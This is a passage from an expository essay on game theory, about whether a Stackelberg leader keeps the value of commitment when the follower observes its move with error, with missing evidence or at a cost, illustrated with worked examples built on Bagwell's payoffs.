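- A follower who is unsure which equilibrium the leader has in mind does best to match the signal, unless it gives the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium a probability below about 1%. The leader therefore guesses that the follower will almost certainly match.
- A leader who is unsure about the follower does best to play C. The follower's noisy Stackelberg plan makes the leader only just willing to play S, so any chance that the follower ignores the signal tips the balance. The follower therefore guesses C.
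- At the start, then, the leader's best reply to its guess is S, and the follower's is to play C whatever the signal. They are in conflict, and one of them has to give way.
- The follower gives way once it puts a weight of 1% on the leader's current choice, because the signal s is then enough to make it play S. The leader would have held out until it put a weight of about 48% on the follower's.
- From then on the leader has good reason to play S, and the follower matches. Only at a weight of 99%, when the follower is about to start ignoring c, does the leader begin to mix in a little C. The process ends at the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

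So an accurate signal helps the leader here because the follower needs very little belief in S to respond. The advantage shrinks as the error grows. In Bagwell's example, this comparison favours the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium up to an error rate of about 14.6% and CC above that, even though the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium exists up to 25%.

Harsanyi and Selten's original theory would have selected CC. Before comparing risks, it identifies the smallest sets of strategies that contain every best reply to themselves, and the only such set in this game consists of CC. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory must keep the mixed equilibria in the comparison, or it could not select one of them. That choice is defensible, but it is close to what Bagwell's defenders dispute, so I don't expect it to persuade them. The tracing argument is stronger than the theory's final selection because it identifies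 an actual weakness of CC, which is that the follower has to be nearly certain that the leader played C to ignore an accurate signal. Van Damme himself remarks that the requirements a rational solution should meet may easily conflict.

### A strict equilibrium against a weak one

Adolph and Wolfstetter complained that van Damme and Hurkens pass over a strict equilibrium in favour of a weak one. Oechssler and Schlag likewise point out that CC is the only strict equilibrium of the game with error and therefore has many desirable properties. Either player would lose by deviating from CC, so even a player who is slightly unsure of the other has reason to stick to it. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, either player can change its probabilities without losing anything.

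The complaint has some force, but strictness is a matter of degree. At CC, a follower who switches to matching the signal loses only ε. That loss is a millionth of a unit when the error rate is one in a million, and zero when observation is perfect, in which case CC isn't strict at all.

The standard would also count against the textbook Stackelberg equilibrium. That equilibrium is weak even when the follower observes the leader's move without error, since the follower does equally well by matching the move and by always playing S. Economists accept it anyway because it is subgame perfect, so it would be odd to reject the noisy version only because it is also weak.

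The noisy Stackelberg equilibrium is about as robust as a mixed equilibrium can be. It is quasi-strict, meaning that each player gives positive probability to every pure strategy that is a best reply. The leader plays both of its actions with positive probability. The follower has only two best replies, to match the signal and to play S regardless, and it mixes the two. Van Damme reports that every two-player game with finitely many strategies has a quasi-strict equilibrium, whereas many have no strict one.

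None of this shows that real players would reach the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium rather than CC. Oechssler and Schlag found that most of the learning processes they modelled can lead to CC, but in Huck and Müller's experiment, experienced subjects came closer to the Stackelberg outcome.

### What would make an indifferent leader mix correctly

A more serious difficulty is that the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium depends on the leader playing C exactly 1% of the time but gives it no reason to do so. The leader gets 4.99 from either action, so it could just as well never play C or play it half the time.

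If the leader departs from the right proportion, the follower's response pushes the leader back toward it. Too little C leads the follower to ignore c, which makes C attractive to the leader. Too much C leads the follower to match, which makes S attractive. Oechssler and Schlag note that, as long as the follower considers only these two plans, the game has the structure of matching pennies. The players keep adjusting to each other, and the incentives alone don't guarantee that play settles down rather than cycling around the equilibrium.

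One reply is that nobody needs to randomise. Van Damme says a mixed strategy can be read either as deliberate randomisation by the player or as the other players' assessment of what that player will do. On the second reading, the leader picks an action for reasons of its own, and the follower, who doesn't know those reasons, gives S a probability of 99%. The equilibrium then describes two sets of beliefs, each consistent with the other player choosing a best reply. This means the leader doesn't have to randomise, but it does not explain why the follower's doubt should be 1%, exactly equal to the error rate.

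In 1973 Harsanyi offered an explanation that game theorists call purification. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons the other player can't see, such as mood, taste or small costs. Each player then has a definite preference and plays a pure strategy, but the choice looks random to anyone who doesn't know those reasons. As the variations shrink, the observed frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium.

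In Bagwell's example with a 1% error rate, suppose the leader gets a private bonus for playing C, drawn uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01, and the follower gets a similar bonus for playing S. There is then an equilibrium in which the leader plays S unless its bonus for C exceeds about 0.0098, which happens about 1% of the time. After the signal s, the follower always plays S. After c, it plays S if its bonus for S exceeds about 0.0003, which happens about 48.5% of the time, close to the 49% of the original equilibrium. Neither player randomises, and each is indifferent with probability zero. Even with bonuses this small, the leader gets very nearly 4.99 on average.

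Economists often defend mixed equilibria this way elsewhere. In *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002) chose five topics to illustrate game theory's contributions to the study of industries, and one of them pairs mixed equilibria and purification with the theory of sales. So the dispute over Bagwell's example is not between economists who use mixed strategies and those who don't.

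Purification answers the objection that the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium requires people to randomise for no reason, but it does not select that equilibrium. Small private differences support the noisy Cournot equilibrium in the same way, whether or not it is a tipping point, and CC survives them because it is strict. Purification also doesn't explain how the players find the right cut-offs, since an equilibrium requires only that each side's behaviour be reasonable given the other's. The leader with a bonus of 0.0098 is on the margin only because followers respond to c at a particular rate, and followers respond at that rate only because about 1% of leaders are above the margin.

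The mixed equilibrium also demands more of the follower as the signal improves. With an error rate of one in a million, the follower has to believe that about one leader in a million will play C. It is hard to see how anyone could learn this from experience. A follower who thought that one leader in a thousand was different would trust the signal, and the leader would then strictly prefer S. That helps the leader, but the value of commitment would come more from ordinary doubt about who the leader is than from finely balanced randomisation. Such doubt can support commitment even in pure strategies.

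### More leaders and followers

Güth and colleagues extended the analysis to games with any number of leaders and followers. According to Huck and Müller's summary, an equilibrium outcome of the simultaneous-move game in which the leaders play pure strategies is still an equilibrium outcome when the followers observe the leaders with error. The game with error can also have equilibrium outcomes that the simultaneous-move game lacks. The outcome with no advantage from commitment is therefore still an equilibrium outcome with many players, and the question is whether an outcome that rewards commitment is one too.

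On that question, their guarantee that at least one subgame-perfect outcome approximately survives a small error is weaker than van Damme and Hurkens's result for one leader and one follower. A game with many players may have several subgame-perfect outcomes, and the one that survives may not be the one a given leader prefers.

The guarantee also applies only to generic payoffs, which excludes exact ties and other coincidences, but in a market people may create ties on purpose. In *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, Bhaskar (2009) studied leaders who, before they can act, must buy an essential input at a price set by its supplier. He showed that no mixed equilibrium of the game with error comes close to the outcome under perfect observation.

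Suppose the leader in Bagwell's example needs an input to play S, and a supplier can produce it at no cost. With perfect observation, S is worth 5 to the leader and C is worth 4, so the supplier charges 1 and keeps the whole value of the commitment. Now suppose the follower observes the leader's action with a small error. If the leader always bought the input, the follower would ignore the signal and the leader would stop buying. So the leader has to buy most of the time but not always, which it will do only if the price makes it indifferent. But a supplier earning any profit would then cut its price very slightly and sell every time. The leader can therefore stay indifferent only if the price is zero, because the supplier then gains nothing from extra sales.

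In this version the leader still plays S with probability 0.99 when the error rate is 1%, and it gets 4.99, whereas the supplier would leave it 4 under perfect observation. The commitment still has its value, but the leader receives that value instead of the supplier. An earlier working paper, *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment*, gives the two exceptions. The outcome under perfect observation can be approximated if it does not require commitment or if the price setters have no monopoly power.

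## The reply that doubt about the leader restores the value

In a mixed equilibrium, the follower is unsure what the leader did because leaders randomise. Doubt can also arise because leaders differ in their costs, make mistakes, or follow habits regardless of the incentives. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that some such doubt is nearly always present in practice. Bagwell's follower has none, because game theorists treat a correct equilibrium belief as if it were an observed fact. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think few real observers are that sure of an action they have not seen.

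Their objection leaves open how much doubt is enough, and what the doubt has to be about.

### Leaders who ignore the incentives

The simplest case adds fixed types to Bagwell's example. Some leaders always play S, some always play C, and the rest choose strategically. The follower knows how common each type is but not which one it faces. The numbers below come from applying Bayes' rule to Bagwell's payoffs, not from a published paper.

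Let m be the share of leaders who play S, whether by habit or by choice. As before, the follower answers s with S if m is above ε, and answers c with C if m is below 1 − ε. So the follower matches the signal when m is between ε and 1 − ε. A strategic leader then plays S if the error rate is below 25%.

Suppose the error rate is 1%, and 2% of leaders always play S and another 2% always play C. Whatever the strategic leaders do, m is between 2% and 98%, so the follower always matches the signal. A strategic leader then gets 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so all strategic leaders play S. This is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed. If the follower saw nothing, strategic leaders would play C and get 4, so the value of commitment is 0.98.

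In 10,000 games, 9,800 leaders now play S and 200 play C. The signal c appears 98 times by mistake and 198 times correctly. Because it is right about two times in three, the follower has a definite reason to answer it with C, and no leader has to randomise to keep the signal credible.

The two fixed types matter for different reasons, as the equilibria with a 1% error rate show.

| Always play S | Always play C | What strategic leaders do in equilibrium | Their payoff |
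| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Play S 99% of the time, or 1% of the time, or never | 4.99, 4.01 or 4 |
| 0 | 2% | Always play S, or play it about 1% of the time, or never | 4.98, 4.01 or 4 |
| 2% | 0 | Play S about 99% of the time | 4.99 |
| 2% | 2% | Always play S | 4.98 |

Leaders who always play C make the signal c believable. If such leaders are more common than errors in the signal, strategic leaders can commit to S for certain. But CC remains an equilibrium, because a follower who expects every strategic leader to play C still treats the signal s as an error.

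If some leaders always play S, the follower can believe the signal s, and CC is no longer an equilibrium. Even if every strategic leader played C, 2% of leaders would still play S, so the follower would answer s with S, and each strategic leader would want to switch to S. The noisy Cournot equilibrium also disappears, because it requires S to be no more common than errors. Since no leaders always play C, strategic leaders must sometimes play C themselves, which leaves only the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. A few leaders who always play S are therefore enough to select this equilibrium, whereas van Damme and Hurkens needed a theory of equilibrium selection to do so.

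These results depend on how common the fixed types are relative to errors. If the error rate rises to 5% while each fixed type stays at 2%, all three kinds of equilibrium return, including CC. Strategic leaders can then get the benefit of commitment only by playing C often enough to bring C's share of all leaders' play up to 5%.

Fixed types need not be irrational. A leader who gets a private benefit of more than 0.96 from playing C would play C even against a follower who matches, and one who gets a private benefit of more than 1 from playing S would play S even against a follower who ignores the signal. The purification argument uses private benefits of the same kind, but much smaller. For doubt to restore the value, it must concern the leader's action. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's chain-store model, the firms doubted only whether the monopolist could commit, and their signal remained useless.

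### Mistakes in carrying out the action

Doubt can also arise if all leaders want to take the same action but sometimes take a different one by mistake. Game theorists call these mistakes trembles. *Commitment, Trembling Hand Imperfection and Observability in Games* (Adolph, 1996) combines them with Bagwell's noisy signal.

Suppose the leader in Bagwell's example trembles, performing the wrong action with probability t, and the signal depends on the action performed rather than the one intended. The share of S is 1 − t if the leader intends S and t if it intends C. By the earlier condition, the follower matches the signal if trembles are more common than signal errors. With a tremble rate of 2% and a signal error rate of 1%, the leader expects a payoff of 4.96 from intending S and 4.04 from intending C, so the only equilibrium is close to the Stackelberg outcome. If the tremble rate is 0.5%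 instead, the follower ignores the signal, and the leader intends C in the only pure equilibrium.

The same holds however rare both kinds of mistake are. If trembles have a probability of two in a million and errors one in a million, the leader gets almost exactly 5. Huck and Müller's one-sentence summary of Adolph's result seems to reverse the condition. They say the pure equilibrium approaches that of the simultaneous-move game as long as errors are unlikely relative to trembles, but the calculation gives that outcome when errors are more likely than trembles.

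Trembles help only if the signal reflects the leader's action. Suppose it reflected the leader's intention instead, with the same 1% error. A follower who expects the leader to intend S would treat every signal of C as an error, and would think a tremble equally likely after either signal. The follower would therefore ignore the signal, and the leader would lose the value of commitment, however often leaders trembled.

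*Reputation with noisy precommitment* (Levine and Martinelli, 1998) studies a leader who commits once and then faces a series of short-lived followers. The noise in the signal disappears over time, which seems to give a leader who expects a long game a reason to choose the Stackelberg action. But if every such leader chooses it, the followers may ignore the signal, and the leader no longer has that reason. The paper shows that this paradox is resolved if the leader might choose another action by mistake and the signal is informative enough.

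Bagwell's payoffs illustrate why both conditions matter. Suppose each round adds one report about the leader's original action, each report is wrong 10% of the time, and followers give S a prior probability of 98%. The prior odds are 49 to 1 in favour of S, and each report of C divides them by 9. After one report of C, the odds are still more than 5 to 1 for S, so the follower plays S. After two, the odds favour C, so the follower plays C. If the prior were exactly 1, no number of reports of C would change the follower's reply.

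With these numbers, a leader who commits to C exploits the first follower and is found out later. Over two rounds C yields 10.38 and S yields 9.98, but over three rounds S yields slightly more, 14.98 against 14.92. Which commitment is better therefore depends on the length of the game, which only the leader knows in Levine and Martinelli's model.

Imperfect rationality can also restore the value of commitment when the follower bears a cost to observe the leader. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that even a small cost destroys this value in many standard games with fully rational players. The value returns in a quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

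### Leaders with different costs

*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi 1999) does not rely on fixed types or mistakes. In its model, the follower observes the leader's action with error, and the leader has private information, such as its production cost, that does not directly enter the follower's payoff. The leader's cost matters to the follower only as a clue to how much the leader produces.

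If leaders with low costs produce more than leaders with high costs, a follower can know exactly how each type behaves and still not know what this leader did. The follower therefore uses the report, and the leader has a reason to influence it. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Maggi found that when the error is small, every equilibrium outcome is close to the Stackelberg outcome, "except for a possible interval of pooling". In pooling, leaders of different types choose the same action. If all types did so, the follower would again be certain of the action, and Bagwell's argument would apply.

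Apart from that exception, Maggi's conclusion is stronger than van Damme and Hurkens's, because it covers all the equilibria, including those in pure strategies.

How small the error must be depends on how much leaders differ. A simple duopoly example, which is not Maggi's, makes the relation exact. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 130 minus their total output. The follower's unit cost is 10, and the leader's is normally distributed with a mean of 10. The follower sees the leader's output plus a normally distributed error.

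If the report is one unit higher than expected, the follower raises its estimate of the leader's output by some amount k, between 0 and 1, and cuts its own output by half of that. In the equilibrium where the leader's output falls in a straight line as its cost rises, its average output is

120/(3 − k).

This is 40, the Cournot output, if the follower ignores the report (k = 0), and 60, the Stackelberg output, if the follower trusts it completely (k = 1).

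Bayes' rule sets k equal to the variance of the leader's output divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Since each extra unit of cost lowers the leader's output by 1/(2 − k), it follows that

k(2 − k)²/(1 − k) = (spread of costs / spread of errors)²,

where the spread is the standard deviation. Only the ratio matters. The last column below gives the value of commitment for a leader with average cost, who would earn 1,600 if the follower saw nothing and 1,800 if the follower saw its output exactly and had no doubt about it.

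| Spread of costs relative to errors | k | Leader's average output | Value of commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 0.0025 | 40.0 | 0.7 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 43.6 | 65 |
| Ten times | 0.99 | 59.7 | 200 |

If the error has a spread of 0.1 units of output, a spread of 1 in costs gives the leader almost the whole advantage, while a spread of 0.01 gives it almost none. In Bagwell's theorem the cost spread is exactly zero, so the ratio is zero however small the error is. The advantage grows gradually as leaders' costs become more varied or the follower's information improves, whereas the game with two actions has a sharp threshold.

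For many markets this seems a more natural defence of commitment than the mixed equilibria, because rivals rarely know each other's costs exactly. It still depends on how the small doubt about costs compares with the small error in observing output, and either could be larger. If all firms in an industry use the same well-known technology but learn each other's output from rumours, the industry could be closer to Bagwell's case.

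### When the follower gains from the signal

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer try to bring these cases under one condition: commitment is valuable to the leader when information about the leader's action is valuable to the follower. They acknowledge that this is a new perspective on the value of commitment and not strictly a new result.

In Bagwell's example, the follower gets 4 when it sees nothing and 2 when it sees the leader's move. This makes the condition look odd, but the comparison changes both what the follower knows and what the leader knows about the follower. To isolate the effect of the follower's own information, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer suppose that chance decides whether the follower gets a signal, and that the leader does not learn the outcome. The value of information is then the difference between what an informed and an uninformed follower would get in the same equilibrium.

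In their example, the leader chooses between a moderate and a large output. If the leader's output is moderate, the follower gets 6 from producing a moderate amount and 4 from producing less. If it is large, the follower gets 1 from producing a moderate amount and 2 from producing less. Suppose the leader chooses the moderate output one time in three. An uninformed follower then averages 8/3 whichever reply it chooses, while an informed follower can match its reply to the leader's choice and average 10/3, so the information is worth 2/3.

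If the follower knows the leader's payoffs and the equilibrium is pure, the value of information is zero. The value can be positive if the leader randomises or if different types of leader act differently. Even then, at least one signal must make the follower prefer a different reply from the one it would choose without a signal.

The earlier case with 2% fixed types each way meets this requirement. A follower who matches the signal averages 2.03, and one who always plays S averages 2.02. The signal is worth only 0.01 to the follower, but it makes commitment worth 0.98 to a strategic leader.

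Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer state in their abstract that a positive value of information is sufficient for a positive value of commitment, and they later argue that it is also necessary when the follower is free to ignore the signal. Both claims have exceptions in Bagwell's game. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, commitment is valuable even though the signal is worth nothing to the follower, so a positive value of information is not always necessary.

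For an exception to sufficiency, suppose 60% of leaders always play S, 20% always play C, and the rest are strategic. A follower who saw nothing would play S, so the strategic leaders would play C and get 6. With a signal that is wrong 1% of the time, the follower matches the action it indicates, and a strategic leader can get no more than 4.98. The signal is worth 0.19 to the follower, but the value of commitment is −1.02, because strategic leaders do better when the follower can't tell them from the many who always play S.

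If the signal has positive value, the follower's reply must depend on it, so the leader's action influences the follower. Whether the leader is better off than if nobody were watching depends on what the follower would have assumed without the signal. In Bagwell's original setting, the follower would have assumed C, and the condition works as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer intend.

### Reputations that wear out

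So far the follower's doubt has been fixed, but when the same leader acts repeatedly, followers learn about the leader and their doubt may disappear. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived leader who faces a new follower in every round. The leader and the follower choose simultaneously, and everyone later sees a noisy signal of the leader's action. A normal leader can choose differently each round, but there is some chance that the leader is a fixed type, who cannot.

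In their main example, the leader's payoffs are Bagwell's minus 3, and the follower again does best to match the leader's action. With the 3 added back for comparison, a patient leader can average at most 4.875 in equilibrium if followers know that the leader is normal and each signal is wrong 10% of the time. The leader gets exactly this payoff in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium at the same error rate.

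A small chance that the leader is a fixed type that always plays S raises this limit. As Cripps and colleagues report, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992 that a sufficiently patient normal leader then averages nearly 5 or more in every equilibrium, because it can build a reputation by acting like the fixed type. If the fixed type instead plays S slightly more than half the time, the guarantee rises to nearly 5.5, because the follower still does best to play S and the leader gets 5 about half the time and 6 otherwise.

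Some leaders want a reputation for responding to circumstances that followers can't see. In *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025), followers observe the leader's past actions but not the private signals behind them. For instance, a firm might gain a reputation for fighting half its rivals, though no one can check that it fought the right half. Luo and Wolitzky show that the leader can still secure its Stackelberg payoff if followers can statistically distinguish the relevant fixed types and the Stackelberg strategy is "confound-defeating", which roughly means that the leader would not prefer another way of producing the same frequencies of actions.

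Cripps and colleagues found that under imperfect monitoring such a reputation is temporary if the behaviour is not an equilibrium of the single-round game. Always playing S is not an equilibrium of that game, because a normal leader always does better in the current round by playing C. In every equilibrium of the repeated game, followers eventually learn that a normal leader is normal, and play approaches an equilibrium of the game without doubt about the leader's type. The theorem assumes full support, signals that let followers eventually identify any constant behaviour, and a unique best reply to the fixed type.

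Part of the reason is Bagwell's own argument. Suppose a normal leader were certain to play S in some round, as the fixed type is. Followers could not use that round's signal to tell the two types apart, so their opinion of the leader would not change. If later play depends only on that opinion, the leader has no reason to play S. It must therefore play C with some probability, so each signal reveals a little about its type. Cripps and colleagues extend the conclusion to equilibria in which later play can depend on the history in other ways.

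This learning can be very slow. If a normal leader played S 95% of the time and signals were wrong 10% of the time, followers would need roughly 570 rounds to lower their probability that the leader is a fixed type from 50% to 1%. A long record also makes any one signal less important, so the leader loses almost nothing by deviating once, but many such deviations eventually destroy the reputation. If followers saw every action exactly, a single C would expose the leader at once, and the threat of exposure could sustain the reputation for ever.

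The result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's. They hold the initial doubt fixed and measure payoffs from the start of the game for ever more patient leaders. Cripps and colleagues hold both the doubt and the leader's patience fixed and ask what eventually happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each round count 1% less than the one before, the first 300 rounds account for about 95% of the total weight. A reputation that lasted that long would give the leader most of its benefit even if it later collapsed. Followers who arrived after the collapse would see little of the behaviour that the reputation was based on, and an outsider who doesn't know how long the leader has been active can't tell whether the collapse has already happened.

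Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing the doubt about the leader, such as a leader whose type can change. In the earlier calculation, types are fixed, but the doubt is still renewed if each follower meets a new leader from the same population, because learning about one leader does not remove the 2% doubt about the next. When a firm has faced the same rivals for decades, nothing renews their doubt unless its owners, managers or costs sometimes change without the rivals knowing.

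## False, missing and costly evidence

Bagwell's theorem covers the case in which the follower always receives a report and any report may be false. Observation is often imperfect in other ways. A seller may never get the letter reporting a buyer's bet. An inspector may overlook violations but never report one that didn't happen. A firm may have to pay to find out what its rival has built. These differences can matter more to the leader than the size of the error.

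### Four kinds of evidence

The table compares four kinds of evidence in Bagwell's two-action game. The first row repeats earlier results. The other three come from the calculations below, not from a published paper. These calculations use Bagwell's payoffs and assume that a follower with proof of the leader's action plays the best reply to it.

| What can go wrong | Equilibria when errors are rare | Leader's payoff at a 1% error rate | Commitment can pay up to an error rate of |
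| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either action can be reported as the other | CC is the only pure one; two are mixed, one near SS and one near CC | 4, 4.99 or 4.01 | 25% |
| S can go unreported, but no one reports S falsely | Only a mixed one, near SS | 4.99 | 50% |
| C can pass as S, but S is always reported | SS and CC are both pure; one near CC is mixed | 5, 4 or 4.01 | 50% |
| The follower sees the truth or nothing | Only SS | 5 | 50% |

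In the second row, a report of S is proof, but silence is ambiguous. Schelling's buyer could be in this position if a seller who sees the signed bet knows it exists, but one who sees nothing can't tell whether there is no bet or the letter was lost. The leader cannot play S for certain, because the follower would then attribute any silence to a lost letter and play S anyway, so the leader would do better with C. The leader cannot play C for certain either, because by switching to S it would produce proof 99% of the time and expect 4.98 instead of 4.

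So the leader has to randomise. With an error rate of ε, it plays S with probability 1/(1 + ε), which makes S and C equally likely when the follower hears nothing. In that case the follower plays S with probability (1 − 2ε)/(2 − 2ε), a little under one half, and the leader's expected payoff is 5 − ε/(1 − ε). The outcome is close to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, but CC is no longer an equilibrium.

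In the third row, a report of C is proof but a report of S is ambiguous, as when an inspector sometimes misses a violation. If the follower expects S, it plays S after a report of S and would play C after a report of C. The leader then gets 5 from S and 4 + 2ε from C, so it plays S, and no one has to randomise. The leader would get the full 5 even if 40% of violations went unnoticed. But CC is also an equilibrium. A follower who is certain of C treats a report of S as a missed violation and still plays C, so the leader gains nothing by playing S.

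In the fourth row, the follower sees the leader's action with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. If the follower's action is held fixed, playing S instead of C lowers the leader's payoff by 1. But it also raises the chance that the follower plays S by p, which adds 2p to the leader's expected payoff. The leader therefore plays S if p is above one half, whatever the follower does when it sees nothing. A follower who sees nothing can infer this and plays S too. So the leader keeps the whole value of commitment in the only equilibrium when evidence is missing 40% of the time, whereas false reports at a rate of one in a million remove that value from every pure equilibrium.

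The last three rows are cases of a general rule. Suppose the follower gets proof of S with probability a when the leader plays S, gets proof of C with probability b when the leader plays C, and otherwise sees nothing. SS is an equilibrium if b is at least one half, and CC is an equilibrium if a is at most one half. Whether a commitment to S can hold therefore depends on how often the follower would catch a breach. If the follower can confirm often enough that the leader kept to S, that rules out CC, the outcome without commitment.

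A leader can therefore profit from a commitment that no one sees, provided the follower would probably see its absence. Poulsen and Poulsen (2008), in *A note on commitment when there are errors in communication*, found the same in a game where an incumbent firm decides whether to fight a potential entrant. In one equilibrium, the incumbent commits to fighting even though the entrant cannot observe this decision. The incumbent benefits because the entrant would probably observe a decision to accommodate entry.

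The result in the third row depends on S never being misreported as C. If that happens even once in a million times, every signal is possible after every action, so Bagwell's theorem applies and CC is again the only pure equilibrium. However, very little doubt about the leader is enough to keep the signal useful. If 10% of violations pass as S and one report in a million is a false alarm, the follower answers a report of C with C as long as it thought beforehand that the chance of C was above roughly 1.1 in a million. Few real observers are more certain than that, so in practice evidence that hardly ever produces false alarms works much like evidence that never does.

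### When the follower sees the truth or nothing

The sharp jump at one half in the fourth row is specific to Bagwell's payoffs, in which playing S lowers the leader's payoff by the same amount whatever the follower does. In the duopoly example that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer used to measure the value of information, the leader's loss from producing a large amount instead of a moderate one depends on the follower's output. If the follower produces a moderate amount, the leader gets 6 from a moderate output and 4 from a large one. If the follower produces less, those payoffs are 10 and 7.

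If the follower sees the leader's output with a probability of up to 2/3, the leader produces the moderate amount and gets 6. If the probability is 3/4 or higher, it produces the large amount and gets 7. Between 2/3 and 3/4 there is no pure equilibrium, because the leader would rather produce whichever of the two amounts the follower does not expect. The leader therefore randomises, and its payoff rises steadily from 6 to 7 as the probability increases. At a probability of 0.7, it gets 6.4.

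With many possible outputs, the gain is gradual over the whole range. Take the earlier duopoly in which the price is 130 minus total output, and let both firms have a known unit cost of 10. If the follower sees the leader's output with probability p, the leader produces

120/(3 − p).

This is the earlier formula with p in place of k, so the leader's output again ranges from 40 to 60. At p = 0.5 the leader produces 48, and the value of commitment is 128 out of a possible 200. At p = 0.9 the value is 196.

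Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, tested a duopoly of this kind in the laboratory. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choice, but less than the theory predicts.

Missing evidence does so little harm because the follower can't dismiss the evidence it does see. The follower learns the truth with some probability, whether or not it expected to learn anything, and the leader has to take that into account. The follower might prefer not to know, since it does better under CC than under SS. If it could choose whether to look, the leader's position would be weaker.

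### Paying to look

Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, let the follower choose whether to pay a fee to see the leader's action without error. A follower that doesn't pay sees nothing. The leader doesn't learn whether the follower paid. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's summary, the value of commitment is lost in every pure equilibrium, however small the fee, but a mixed equilibrium preserves all of it if the fee is low enough.

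Suppose, with Bagwell's payoffs, that the follower must pay a fee to see the leader's move. If the leader is certain to play S, the follower already knows what it would see, so it saves the fee and plays S. The leader then switches to C. If the leader is certain to play C, the follower again saves the fee and plays C, and the leader has no reason to change. CC is therefore the only pure equilibrium, as it is when reports can be false.

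Now suppose the leader plays C some of the time, and a follower who has not looked plays S. Looking gains the follower nothing if the leader has played S, but gains it 1 if the leader has played C, because the follower can then answer with C and get 4 instead of 3. The follower is therefore indifferent between looking and not looking when the leader plays C with probability k.

The leader must also be indifferent between S and C. S gives it 5, because the follower plays S whether or not it has looked. C gives it 4 if the follower looks and 6 if it doesn't. If the follower looks with probability h, C gives the leader 6 − 2h on average. S therefore gives 2h − 1 more than C, as in the case where chance decides what the follower sees, and the leader is indifferent only when the follower looks half the time.

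In a third equilibrium, the follower also looks half the time but plays C when it has not looked. With a fee of 0.01, the three equilibria are as follows.

| Leader plays S | Follower looks | Follower's action if it has not looked | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff after fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | Half the time | S | 5 | 2.01 |
| 0.01 | Half the time | C | 4 | 3.97 |
| 0 | Never | C | 4 | 4 |

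In the first equilibrium the leader gets the full 5 for any fee below one half, whereas false reports reduce its payoff a little even in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. Once the fee is above one half, looking is never worth the fee, and only CC is left. The follower's payoff in the first equilibrium is 2 + k, so it gains from a higher fee. This is because the leader then has to play C more often to make looking worthwhile, and the follower gets more when the leader plays C.

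The equilibrium has the same weakness as the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, since the leader's own payoffs give it no reason to play C exactly 1% of the time. If the follower sees the action by chance 60% of the time, the leader strictly prefers S, and SS is the only outcome. If the follower chose to look 60% of the time, the leader would again always play S, but then the follower would stop paying to look. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that commitment keeps its value only if the follower either can't avoid seeing the action at least some of the time or has something to gain from looking.

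### Why mixing fails in many markets and contests

In games with a continuous range of actions, the mixed equilibrium may not exist. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests in which two parties, such as lobby groups competing over a law, spend effort to win a prize. Each party's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with its rival's. The second party can pay a fee to see how much effort the first has made. Morgan and Várdy proved that, for any positive fee and in every equilibrium, the first party gets exactly what it would get if both moved at once.

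The proof depends on each party's payoff in these contests being strictly concave in its own effort. This means that the payoff rises to a single peak, and that an average of two different efforts gives a higher payoff than the average of their two payoffs.

- A follower who has looked has one best reply, because its payoff has one peak.
- A follower who has not looked faces an average of several such payoffs, weighted by its beliefs. An average of strictly concave payoffs is also strictly concave, so this follower has one best effort as well.
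- The leader faces an average of two cases, one in which the follower has looked and one in which it has not. Its payoff is strictly concave in both, so it too has one best effort, and it will not randomise.
- A follower who knows this can work out the leader's effort without paying. It never looks, and the leader may as well be moving at the same time.

A leader in Bagwell's game can be indifferent between S and C because it has no options in between. In the duopoly, the leader can also choose intermediate outputs. If the follower looks half the time and the leader is indifferent between producing 40 and 60, it would earn 75 more by producing 50. A leader who would benefit from being unpredictable therefore can't keep to a mixed strategy, because one output is always better than the rest.

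Morgan and Várdy extended the result to contests in which each party chooses when to act. A lobby group, for example, may easily notice that its rival has been active but have to do research to learn how much the rival has spent. Here too, the option of moving first is worth nothing. Their later paper, *The Fragility of Commitment*, covers many other standard games, including Stackelberg's model of output competition and price competition between firms with different products. It also applies the result to indirect commitment, in which what a firm does in one market changes its incentives in another.

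This result is stronger than Bagwell's or Várdy's, because the main reply to both was to allow mixed strategies. But it holds only if the follower can predict the leader's action exactly. Morgan and Várdy themselves give an exception, which they call a tournament, where the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort but not the effort itself. A long jumper, for example, can see how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Luck affects the distance, so a follower who knows the rival's effort still learns something by looking. If the fee is small enough, the follower always pays to look, and the leader keeps the whole value of commitment.

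Private information about the leader should have a similar effect, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out. The duopoly can be used to estimate roughly how much is needed. If the leader's unit cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the follower knows only these figures, the follower gains one quarter of the variance of the leader's output by seeing that output. Low-cost leaders produce more than high-cost ones, and the difference is twice as large if they expect the follower to look. The gain from looking is therefore 0.0625 if leaders expect never to be observed and 0.25 if they expect always to be.

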